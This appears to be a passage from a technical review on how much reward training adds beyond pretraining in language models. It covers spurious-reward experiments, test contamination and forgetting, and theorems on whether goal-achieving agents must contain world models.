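On 120 AIME problems, the base model scored 10.0% and the reward-trained model scored 19.3%. A combination of the two, in which the base model wrote 96% of the text, scored 18.4%, or about nine-tenths of the improvement. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the reward-trained model's usual first word, alone raised its score to 13.2%.

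A single word can't supply mathematical knowledge, so that part of the improvement must come from knowledge the base model already had. The rest is harder to interpret. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% of the tokens is about 250 choices per answer, and these may include the most difficult ones. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the reward-trained model, probably because the base model's text was more varied.

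### Rewards that have nothing to do with the answer

If reward training mainly brings out existing abilities, a poor reward might work almost as well as a good one. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by measuring how much Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, improved on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

| What earned the reward | Improvement in percentage points |
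|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had whatever it needed to improve. Shao and colleagues point to a habit they call code reasoning, in which the model wrote Python code as part of its solution even though it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of answers without code. After training with any of the uninformative rewards, about 90% or more of its answers contained code.

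The habit of using code can't be the whole explanation. The figures imply that the model's overall score started at 49.4%. If its answers with code had remained as accurate as before, using code every time would have raised the score to 60.9%. That 11.5-point gain is only about half of what random rewards achieved.

A random reward can push a model in a particular direction, even though it should encourage and discourage each habit equally often. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the push to clipping, a limit on how far GRPO can change a token's probability in one round of updates. Suppose the limit is 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit of 1.08, but the limit stops it from falling much below 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.02 is limited in both directions. Over many updates, common choices therefore tend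 to become more common.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead proposes that the model had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems after reading the first 60% of the text, while a Llama model could complete only 3.8%. The 2025 study found that only correct rewards gave steady improvements on new problems. Other researchers argue that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the result, which they say depends on how strong the model is to begin with. The review treats the question as open.

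Contamination is at least part of the explanation. When Shao and colleagues used problems from AIME 2025, which were newer than the models' training data, rewards other than the correct one changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Uninformative rewards also did little for most models outside the Qwen family, and made some worse. These results are a good reason to distrust experiments that use a single model and an old test, but they don't show that correct rewards are unnecessary.

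The difference between model families seems to come from pretraining. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after further pretraining on mathematics, a Llama model responded to reward training much as Qwen models do.

### Experiments that control the pretraining

Unlike Yue, Liu and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that long enough reward training can enable a model to solve some problems that its base model fails to solve even in a great many attempts. But Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe point out in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) that it is usually unclear whether a behaviour that appears after reward training was absent before, merely rare, or already present in the pretraining text.

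Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a small language and pretraining a model only on it. The language's rules replace short strings with single letters. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the word "bae" shrinks first to "bc" and then to "a". The pretraining data consisted of long chains of such steps, each using one rule. The researchers then rewarded the model for reducing a long word to a given letter within 256 tokens. Reducing the hardest words one rule at a time would have exceeded that limit.

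The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts at each. Its average chance of success on them was therefore very probably below one in 10,000. After reward training, the model solved problems of this kind within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules into one step. For example, it went directly from "bae" to "a", a step it had never seen in pretraining.

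The researchers also trained a model to imitate its own successful answers. It improved faster at first but then stopped, partly because it copied invalid steps in those answers. GRPO also learns from failures, so it can discourage steps that are more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

Reward training gave the model an ability it had lacked, but only after suitable pretraining. When the pretraining data rarely contained several shrinking steps in a row, the model never reliably learned the shortcuts. Adding more of these steps without placing them one after another did not help.

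One objection is that the base model already knew every rule and failed only because of the length limit, so the shortcuts are perhaps new only as abbreviations. A second experiment partly addresses this. Abdulsalam and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logical circuits one step at a time, and then trained it on rewards. It again learned shortcuts, and on 7 of 9 circuits it correctly used one that the training had never required. At the four levels where single-step solutions would not fit within the length limit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each level within 16 attempts, so the improvement was much smaller on the hardest problems.

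Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on arithmetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 operations. On new problems in this range, reward training improved pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. Reward training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on problems beyond the pretraining range. Training on much harder problems brought no such improvement.

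Difficulty matters in GRPO because a group of answers that are all wrong gives the model no signal. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a group of 16 answers contains a correct one about 15% of the time. If the chance is one in 10,000, this happens in fewer than two groups in a thousand, so the model hardly ever gets any signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to going beyond the base model, since the problems that most require new reasoning are the ones that give no reward. One way around this is a curriculum that starts with easier problems and gradually makes them harder.

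Zhang, Neubig and Yue also varied how much of a setting a model saw in pretraining. They used problems with the same arithmetic but a different story, such as one about a school instead of a zoo. When simple problems in the new setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the model did not learn to solve harder ones through reward training. When they made up 1%, it learned to solve even problems with 20 operations.

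These experiments largely reconcile the findings of Yue and colleagues with those of their critics. Standard tests of mathematics and programming cover material common in pretraining text, so reward has less to add. Reward can extend a model's abilities on less familiar problems that it solves only occasionally. The evidence comes mostly from artificial tasks and small models, so nobody knows how large the effect is in the best commercial systems.

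*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tests reward training on the same model at successive stages of its pretraining. After 5 billion tokens, when the model had barely begun to learn from text, neither correct nor random rewards improved it. At ten of the eleven later stages, correct rewards gave results between 78 and 99 points better than random ones. Each stage had only two runs with correct rewards, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The content of the reward therefore mattered a great deal, but only after the model had learned enough from pretraining.

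### Combining old skills

Much of the disagreement is now about whether reward can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model separate functions that transform strings of letters. Reward training then taught it to apply one function to the result of another, including in new combinations and with more than two functions. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data did not teach it to do this.

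*Select and Improve* (2026), by contrast, reports that reward training improved a model's performance on chains of three to five problems only if the model had previously imitated examples of two-problem chains. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that became good at two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly finds that practising individual skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, although practising the combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

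The length of the chain may explain some of the difference. If a model gets each part right 20% of the time, it solves a two-part chain 4% of the time, and about half of all groups of 16 answers will contain a success. For a four-part chain, only about one group in 40 will. A model can therefore learn from reward if it starts with pairs, but may get almost no reward to learn from if it starts with longer chains.

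In a longer account of their work, Yuan and colleagues contrast language models with AlphaZero, which learned all its strategy by self-play. A language model's apparent discoveries during reward training, such as stopping to check its work, may be behaviors the base model already had.

### Why reward training forgets less than imitation

When a model learns a new task, it often gets worse at old ones. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reward training with imitation on three language-model tasks (mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools) and one robot task, picking up a can. Both methods could reach similar performance on the new task, but imitation considerably damaged the models' earlier abilities, while reward training left them almost unchanged.

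Their explanation is that reward training changes a model less than training on a teacher's examples does. Suppose a model is asked for an even number, and it answers "4" 40% of the time, "8" 10% of the time and an odd number otherwise. Reward training makes both correct answers more likely, so the model may end up with "4" at 80% and "8" at 20%. Training on examples that all answer "8" would make the model say "8" every time. Both models would then always answer correctly, but the second would have changed much more.

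The researchers measured this distance by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. The distance on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images of digits, and 71% in the language models. When the researchers trained the small network to imitate examples chosen to keep the distance as small as possible, it forgot even less than it did with reward training. Reward training therefore causes less forgetting because the model learns from its own answers, which it was already likely to write, and not because reward itself protects knowledge.

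The same fact helps to explain Yue's results. A model that learns only from its own answers keeps most of what it knew, but it can't easily learn from a solution that it never writes. All of these experiments measured performance on tasks, so they don't show whether developers can also change a model's apparent goals without affecting its knowledge.

### Proofs that nobody could imitate

Most of these experiments use small models and problems with known answers, but the strongest AI systems now solve previously unsolved problems. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that in October 2026 its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave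 of AI results.

The models could not have copied these proofs from known solutions, because there were none. But this doesn't show that reward training gave them the ability to find the proofs. The developers have not disclosed how they trained the models, so outsiders can't separate the effects of pretraining, reward and the number of attempts. When a computer can check proofs automatically, a large pass@k is useful in practice. A system with a one-in-a-million chance of finding a proof on each attempt has about a 95% chance of finding it in three million independent attempts.

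However, making many attempts is unlikely to be enough on its own. A long proof needs many correct steps, so even a small error rate per step makes success extremely rare. Since reward training is known to make models more reliable, it probably played an important part. But this is an inference from smaller models, and a better pretrained model would also make fewer errors.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, November 2026). This is a correlation, and it concerns only one kind of reasoning, but it suggests that pretraining matters in recent systems and is some evidence against the idea that models learn to reason mainly from reward.

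### Learning without human data

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton propose agents that learn continually from the results of their own actions over months or years. Their rewards would come from measurable effects in the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, rather than from a person's opinion of whether an action looks sensible.

Both have since founded companies. Silver left DeepMind and launched Ineffable Intelligence in London in 2026. According to *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026), the company raised $1.1 billion in April, Europe's largest first funding round ever, at a valuation of $5 billion. It intends to use reinforcement learning to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Several of its senior staff worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft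 II.

Sutton started Oak Lab with Khurram Javed in July 2026. They want to build an agent that keeps learning while it operates, from its own experience instead of a human-prepared dataset, and that uses about 20 watts, roughly as much as a human brain (Constantin, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, 2026). Sutton calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and thinks they need fundamentally new ideas.

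If either company built a broadly capable agent without pretraining it on human text, that agent would be much better evidence for the reward-is-enough hypothesis than any language model. Neither Kahn nor Constantin reports any experimental results so far.

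## How much must an agent know about the world to achieve its goal?

The can-collecting robot can choose the right door with two numbers and no map. Sutton nevertheless told Hanson that an agent needs a model of its world to get reward. By contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from sensing and reacting, without any internal representation.

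Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) proves only that at least one of the best controllers of a system responds to each of its states in a fixed way. The response could be the same in every state, which takes no knowledge. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that anything that controls a system well must have a model of it, though many readers have taken it to.

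According to recent theorems, how much an agent must know about the world depends on whether it has one goal in a fixed environment, one goal in a changing environment, or many goals.

### One goal in a fixed environment

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much an observer could learn about an environment from a policy that maximises one reward in it. The environment has n states, with m actions available in each. Transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each possible next state from every state and action. The agent sees its current state, always takes the same action in a given state, and gets a reward that depends only on the state. The observer knows the reward but not the transition probabilities, so it starts by treating all environments as equally likely.

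Harwood and colleagues prove that finding out which policy is optimal gives the observer exactly n log m bits, with the logarithm to base 2. The argument goes as follows:

1. There are mⁿ policies, because a policy chooses one of m actions in each of n states.
2. Almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy. Two policies can tie for first place only if the transition probabilities balance exactly, and the chance of that in a randomly chosen environment is zero.
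3. Every policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. Suppose policy A goes left in some state, policy B goes right there, and they agree everywhere else. Take any environment in which A is optimal and exchange the effects of left and right in that state. B is now optimal. This pairs each environment that favours A with one that favours B, so neither has the larger share.

Each policy therefore has probability 1/mⁿ of being optimal. Learning which of N equally likely possibilities is true gives log N bits, so learning which policy is optimal gives log mⁿ = n log m bits. All of this information is about the environment, because the environment determines which policy is optimal for the given reward.

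With 10 states and 4 actions, there are about a million policies (4¹⁰), and specifying the optimal one takes 10 × 2 = 20 bits. The environment has 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 free transition probabilities. (The factor is 9 rather than 10 because the probabilities of the ten possible next states must add up to 1.) Recording all 360 to the nearest half a percent would take about 2,000 bits, a hundred times as much as the policy. The gap grows with the number of states, so with 1,000 states and 4 actions, the policy takes 2,000 bits and the environment has nearly 4 million free probabilities.

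The 20 bits are about which action is best in each state. If the can-collecting robot always takes the right-hand door, an observer can conclude that that door is better, but not whether it leads to five cans or fifty.

An optimal policy carries the same amount of information about the environment for every reward that isn't constant, but the content can differ. A policy that is optimal for being in the canteen carries information about which actions lead towards the canteen, while one for being in the basement carries information about which lead there. Two optimal policies together carry at most 40 bits, since there are at most mⁿ × mⁿ pairs of policies. They carry less if the goals overlap. For example, a robot that gets two points per can instead of one has the same optimal policy, so the second reward adds no information. At 20 bits per goal, an observer would need the optimal policies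 for at least a hundred different rewards to determine the ten-state environment to the nearest half a percent.

The exact figure requires an optimal policy that uses no memory or randomness, and an agent that observes the full state. The observer's starting beliefs need not be uniform, but they must not favour any action over another. An observer learns less from the policy if they already know that driving forwards usually works, and n log m is the maximum for any starting beliefs. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information an almost optimal policy carries.

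This only weakly supports Sutton. An agent must know something about the environment it is in to be optimal in every environment, but maximizing a single reward in a fixed environment requires very little knowledge. An agent may still learn far more than it needs, as DreamerV3 does when it reconstructs its camera images.

### One goal in a changing environment

A thermostat keeps a room warm without much knowledge of heating. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines connecting it to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches on a device that makes the room colder. To keep the room warm after any such rewiring, a controller would have to keep track of what causes what.

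Richens and Everitt turned this idea into a theorem. They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent makes a single decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and on some of the variables. Before the decision, someone may intervene in the environment by fixing a variable, shifting or flipping its value, hiding some of the agent's observations, or choosing among such interventions at random. The agent knows which intervention was made but cannot practise under it.

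If the agent decides optimally after every intervention of this kind, then in almost all environments its decisions are enough to work out the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Levine explains it with a choice between two medical treatments, and the same method works for a robot choosing where to look for cans. Suppose the day's cans all end up in either the office or the canteen, and the robot gets a point for choosing the right room. When the staff hold a meeting, the cans end up in the canteen 80% of the time. An experimenter who doesn't know this figure can work it out from the robot's choices. She arranges a meeting with probability α, and otherwise puts the cans in the office herself. The robot knows α but not which of the two she did. The cans are in the canteen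 with probability 0.8α, so the robot should go there once this exceeds 0.5, which happens when α passes 0.625. The experimenter raises α until the robot switches rooms, then calculates 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. With enough mixtures of this kind, she can recover the other probabilities and work out which variables cause which.

Such an agent would need to know what causes what, not just which things occur together. Suppose a disease causes positive test results, and a doctor has perfect records of how often the two coincide. A faulty batch of kits that makes every test positive leaves the disease as common as before, but a vaccine that eliminates the disease makes positive tests rarer. To respond correctly to both changes, the doctor has to know that the disease causes the result and not the other way round. In general, nobody can establish this from records of the two variables alone.

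The theorem covers only variables that influence the utility, directly or through other variables, although the abstract's phrase "the data generating process" sounds broader. These variables can include the agent's observations, which affect the utility through its decisions. The robot has to know how meetings affect the cans and how anything else affects the meetings, but not where people keep their umbrellas, because the umbrellas don't affect the cans.

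This limit matters for Richens and Everitt's suggestion about narrow training. They argue that an agent trained to maximise reward across many environments has an incentive to learn a causal model, which it could then use for any other task in the same environment. They cite Silver and his co-authors here because this might explain how a narrow objective produces general competence. But a model that covers only the causes of one utility would help with another objective only if that objective depended on the same variables. Richens and Everitt also warn that even if an agent has an incentive to learn a causal model, its training data may not contain enough information to do so.

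The theorem has other conditions:

- The agent's decision must not change the variables that influence the utility. The robot's choice of room doesn't move the cans, so this example qualifies, but most reinforcement learning tasks don't. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them.
- The person who extracts the model must know the utility.
- "Almost all" environments excludes some special cases. If a variable makes the number of cans vary more from day to day without changing the average, an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to respond to it, and its decisions contain no trace of it.
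- If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible utility, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong and weak causal links may be missing.

The most demanding condition is that the agent must cope with interventions on every variable, including hidden ones. Richens and Everitt compare this to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment with various side effects, and who has to make good decisions without experimenting first. No doctor could do this for every possible treatment. An agent that copes with fewer changes presumably needs less causal knowledge, as Richens and Everitt expect, but their theorem doesn't specify how much less. Nobody knows how many experiments the extraction would take if the experimenter saw only individual actions, and Levine lists this as an open problem.

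The squirrel in *Reward is Enough*, whose surroundings keep changing, is closer to this kind of agent than to the one Harwood and colleagues describe. If rich environments do require world models, constant change is a more convincing reason than reward alone.

### Many goals

The third theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies a goal-conditioned agent, which takes a goal as input and acts to achieve it. The environment has finitely many states, and its transition probabilities don't change over time. The agent can observe all the states, can get from any one to any other, and makes no random choices.

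A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each of which the agent must meet now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. With δ = 0.5, it may be only half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent.

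Richens and colleagues prove that anyone with access to the policy can then calculate an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.5 and goals of depth 101, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. At depth 10,001, it is at most 0.01.

| Transition probability | Failure rate | Depth | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
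| 0.5 | 0.5 | 101 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10,001 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 10,001 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 101 | 0.006 |

At depth 5 the guarantee is worthless, because an error of 0.5 in either direction covers everything from 0 to 1. At depth 10,001 even an agent that achieves a hundredth of the best possible success rate must have quite accurate information. The error of 0.006 in the last row is small, but it is six times the probability itself, so a robot could meet this standard without knowing that a particular staircase makes it fall once in a thousand trips.

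### How the questions work

The proof obtains each probability by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of the robot's pushes, and an engineer wants to work out this figure from the robot's behaviour. She gives it the goal of doing one of two things:

- sounding its horn, then pushing the door ten times and getting it open at most k times
- flashing its lamp, then pushing the door ten times and getting it open more than k times

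The robot has to commit to one of the two outcomes with its first action. For k = 6, the chance of at most six openings is 35% and the chance of more than six is 65%, so an optimal robot flashes its lamp. For k = 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it sounds its horn. The engineer increases k from zero, sees the robot switch from lamp to horn at 7, and estimates the probability of an opening as 7/10.

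A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 has more freedom, because it may choose the worse option as long as that option's chance of success is at least half of the better one's. At k = 6 it may sound its horn, since 35% is more than half of 65%, but at k = 5 the chances are 15% and 85%, so it must flash its lamp. By the same reasoning, it must have switched to the horn by k = 8. The engineer's estimate will therefore be between 0.6 and 0.8. With more pushes, the proportion that open the door tends to be closer to its average, so the estimate is more accurate. Each push adds two subgoals, reaching the door and getting the specified result, and the initial signal adds one, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21 and 5,000 pushes make one of depth 10,001.

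The same engineer could learn nothing of this kind from a robot that must meet every goal at the next step. Such a robot only needs to know which action is most likely to reach the target. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices, even if they are all optimal, put no limit on any single transition probability. In an environment where all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever those effects are, so the robot's choices are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1.

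This reasoning also applies to an agent that maximises one reward over a long time. If its actions make no difference, every policy is optimal. Harwood and colleagues' calculation gives exact ties no weight, but there are environments arbitrarily close to this one in which a given policy is the only optimal one. The 20 bits in the earlier example therefore contain only comparisons between actions, not even a rough estimate of any one probability. The either-or goals produce estimates because they require the agent to compare an action's success with its failure.

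Harwood and colleagues object that these goals are unnatural, and that achieving them is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. The objection is serious because nobody is likely to ask a robot to get a door open at most six times in ten, and we would expect an agent that can bet well on every transition to have information about every transition. The defence is that an agent that can achieve all goals of a given depth can achieve these too, and that more ordinary sets of goals may lead to the same result. But Richens and colleagues haven't identified such sets, and a robot that can fetch any object in the building may never need to know how often a door sticks, as long as the door opens eventually.

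### An experiment with twenty states

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, then gave them the goals and compared the procedure's estimates with the true probabilities.

| Maximum depth | Average error after 500 steps of training | Average error after 10,000 steps |
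|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Longer goals helped much more when the agents had more training. After only 500 training steps, increasing the goal depth from 10 to 600 made little difference, presumably because the agents had learned too little for longer goals to reveal more. Every agent also failed completely at some goals. This violates the theorem's assumption about failure rates, so the procedure seems to work under weaker conditions than the proof requires.

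However, these agents learned an explicit model of the environment and planned with it. The extraction procedure used only their choices, so the experiment is a fair test of the method, but it is not evidence that an agent built without a model acquires one.

### Does coping with change require more knowledge?

Richens and colleagues argue that coping with changes to an environment requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals in it. Suppose a switch turns on a lamp and a heater in the same time step. To achieve any goal in the building as it is, a robot needs to know only that both come on. If somebody removes the bulb, the robot also needs to know whether the current reaches the heater through the lamp.

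The comparison is right about causes but leaves out breadth. A robot that must find cans after any change to the building needs causal knowledge about whatever affects the cans, while a robot with many goals may need less causal detail but must also know about the umbrellas. Neither kind of knowledge includes the other unless the single utility depends on everything in the environment.

### Random choices and hidden states

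Many reinforcement learning agents choose their actions partly at random, and most cannot observe the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem about many goals to both kinds of agent.

For agents that may choose at random, the error bound requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between the two options of an either-or goal succeeds at least half as often as one that always picks the better option, but its choices contain no information about the door. The errors of 0.1 and 0.01 for a failure rate of 0.5 therefore apply only to agents that never randomise. With a failure rate of 0.25 and a depth of 10,001, Cifuentes's bound for P = 0.5 is about 0.011, compared with 0.008 for an agent that never randomises.

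Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The goal "at most 5 openings in 100 pushes" can be met by about 79 million different sequences of results, whereas each of Cifuentes's goals can be met by only two. Suppose another door opens on 30% of pushes, and the engineer lets the robot choose between aiming for one opening and aiming for three failures in a row. The chances are 30% and 34%, so an optimal robot chooses the failures. If she asks for four failures instead, their chance falls to 24% and the robot chooses the opening. From these two choices, she can calculate that the door opens on between 27.6% and 31.8% of pushes.

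The extension to hidden states is less convincing. Cifuentes proves that the result still holds when the agent can't observe the state, even if every state looks the same to it, because the goals still refer to the true states and have no time limit. After choosing its first action, the agent can move about at random until it happens to have pushed the door often enough, so it may achieve its goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent to which all states look alike could be optimal without knowing anything about the transition probabilities.

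*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) instead requires good performance only on average over the tested goals and allows random choices. Suppose one of two bets wins 90% of the time and the other 10%. If the agent's success rate is at least 95% of the best possible, it can back the worse bet no more than about 6% of the time. If the chances are 55% and 45%, it can back the worse bet up to 27.5% of the time. A good agent must therefore usually choose correctly when the difference is clear, but it can make more mistakes when the options are close.

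When states are hidden, different environments can produce the same observations, so Nayebi proves a theorem about the agent's memory rather than trying to recover the true transition probabilities. Suppose a robot reaches two identical-looking doors by different routes, and one door opens 90% of the time and the other 10%. The robot can bet well on both only if its memory differs after the two routes. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent will distinguish situations its goals never require it to distinguish.

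### Information in a policy and a model the agent can use

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, so leaving out an explicit model doesn't avoid the difficulty of learning one. Whether this is right depends on what counts as having a model. In their theorem, an agent has a model if one can calculate the transition probabilities from its policy. They say this doesn't show that the agent uses the information, for example to plan. Levine makes the same point about the causal theorem, and Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form the information takes.

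The distinction is easiest to see in a robot that looks up its actions in a table. Suppose the table lists the correct first action for every either-or goal in an environment with 10 states and 4 actions. There are 400 transitions to estimate, counting each possible next state separately. An engineer who halves the range of k with each question needs about 13 questions per transition at depth 10,001, or 5,200 in total. She could then calculate the best policy for any goal in that environment. The robot can only find a goal in the table and take the action beside it, so it couldn't pursue a goal that wasn't listed, even though the table contains all the information it needs.

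The proof uses only a small set of goals for each transition, and a table could hold those. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a table of them all would be far too large for any computer. An agent that succeeded at all of them would have to work out its actions from something much more compact, and a model of the environment is the obvious candidate. This is a good argument, but it isn't part of the theorem.

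An agent can also know more than can be extracted from its policy. A robot with a perfect map might be so bad at planning that it fails at most goals, and the extraction procedure could then miss most of the map. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this and say that researchers might still find the knowledge by examining the agent's internal activity.

The theorems concern what information a successful agent's policy must contain, and they don't establish where that information came from. Richens and Everitt write that a robust agent "must have learned" a causal model, but an engineer could have programmed the same policy by hand, and it would contain the same information. AlphaZero's designers, for instance, gave it its knowledge of what each chess move does. Sutton makes the further claim that an agent acquires such information by pursuing reward.

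Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it can use a model. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment by Li and colleagues (2022), who trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The language model developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in the training data. A robot with a table would have nothing comparable to alter, since the table's entries are independent of one another.

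## What does a world model learned for one goal leave out?

An agent's usable world model may cover only part of its world. Researchers usually train a model to predict the next state as accurately as possible, and consider only afterwards how an agent will use it. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues argue that an agent with limited capacity should instead train its model to be right about whatever its planning will need. Two of the paper's four authors, Satinder Singh and David Silver, published the reward-is-enough hypothesis a year later.

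### Models that give the same values

Many planning methods repeat one calculation, called the Bellman operator. It starts from a policy π and a function v that gives each state a number, such as a rough guess at its value. For each state s, it adds the next reward to the discounted number for the state that follows, and takes the average:

T_π v(s) = average of [r + γv(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and the average is over the actions π might choose and the states they might lead to. If the agent repeats the calculation, using each result as the next v, the results approach the true value function of π. For the can-collecting robot that always turns right, if every value starts at zero, the first round gives the passage its correct value of 5. The second round gives the hallway 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

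A model has its own rewards and transition probabilities, so it has its own version of this operator. Two models are value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions if their operators give the same result for every policy and function in those sets. A model that is value equivalent to the real environment can get everything else wrong.

Suppose the robot now works in a row of five rooms with a lamp that is either red or green. A state consists of a room and a lamp colour, so there are ten states. The robot can go left, go right, wait, or press a switch that changes the lamp. It gets a point for every step that ends in the canteen, and the lamp affects neither its reward nor its movements.

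Take a model that has the robot's movements right but predicts a red lamp after every action. From the room next to the canteen, going right succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. If v is 10 in the canteen and 5 next door, the operator gives

0.8 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5) = 8.9

The calculation gives the same result for the model as for the real building, because it doesn't use the lamp's colour. This holds for any function that depends only on the room. The model has no errors that matter for this goal, and planning with it produces an optimal policy.

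If the manager then decides to reward the robot only when the lamp is green, the model predicts no reward for any plan, so the robot has no reason to press the switch or even go to the canteen. Explaining the new reward to the robot wouldn't help, because the model can't predict the lamp's colour.

### How more goals pin the model down

Every new function that a model must handle removes some of its freedom to be wrong. Let |S| be the number of states, |A| the number of actions, m the number of policies and k the number of functions, leaving out any that are combinations of the others. Grimm and colleagues prove that the transition models still allowed can differ in at most this many independent numbers:

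|S|(|S||A| − mk)

The formula comes from counting equations. With ten states and four actions, a table of transition probabilities has 10 × 10 × 4 = 400 entries. Each pairing of a policy with a function gives ten equations, one per state. Four policies are enough to cover all the actions, because each policy can always take a different action. With m = 4, the bound is 360 for one function, 200 for five and 0 for ten, which leaves only the true model.

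The bound of 360 for one function rules nothing out, because an environment of this size has only 360 free probabilities. The bound doesn't account for the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. With that requirement included, a single function that isn't the same in every state leaves at most 320 free probabilities.

The lamp example corresponds to k = 5, because any function of the room alone is a combination of five functions, each of which is 1 in one room and 0 in the others. For each of the 40 pairs of state and action, the remaining 200 numbers give how the chance of ending up in each room divides between a red lamp and a green one. Also rewarding the robot for visiting the office or the storeroom wouldn't reduce the 200, so the robot could learn any number of such goals without having to learn about the lamp.

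However, k is not the number of goals, because planning for even one goal goes through a series of functions, from the first guess to the final values. If everything in the environment affects the reward, those functions may be varied enough to determine the whole model. Sutton's claim that an agent needs a model to get reward is therefore much more plausible in an environment with few irrelevant details.

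The bound also depends on the set of policies. With only one policy, it is still 300 after ten functions, because those functions give no information about actions that the policy never takes. Richens and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion, that agents need accurate transition probabilities to succeed at enough varied goals.

The original definition is stricter than planning requires, since a model that is right for every policy and every function must be right about the lamp. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that each policy have the same value function in the model as in the real environment. Many different models can meet this condition even when it covers all policies, and the paper proves that a policy optimal in any of them is also optimal in the real environment.

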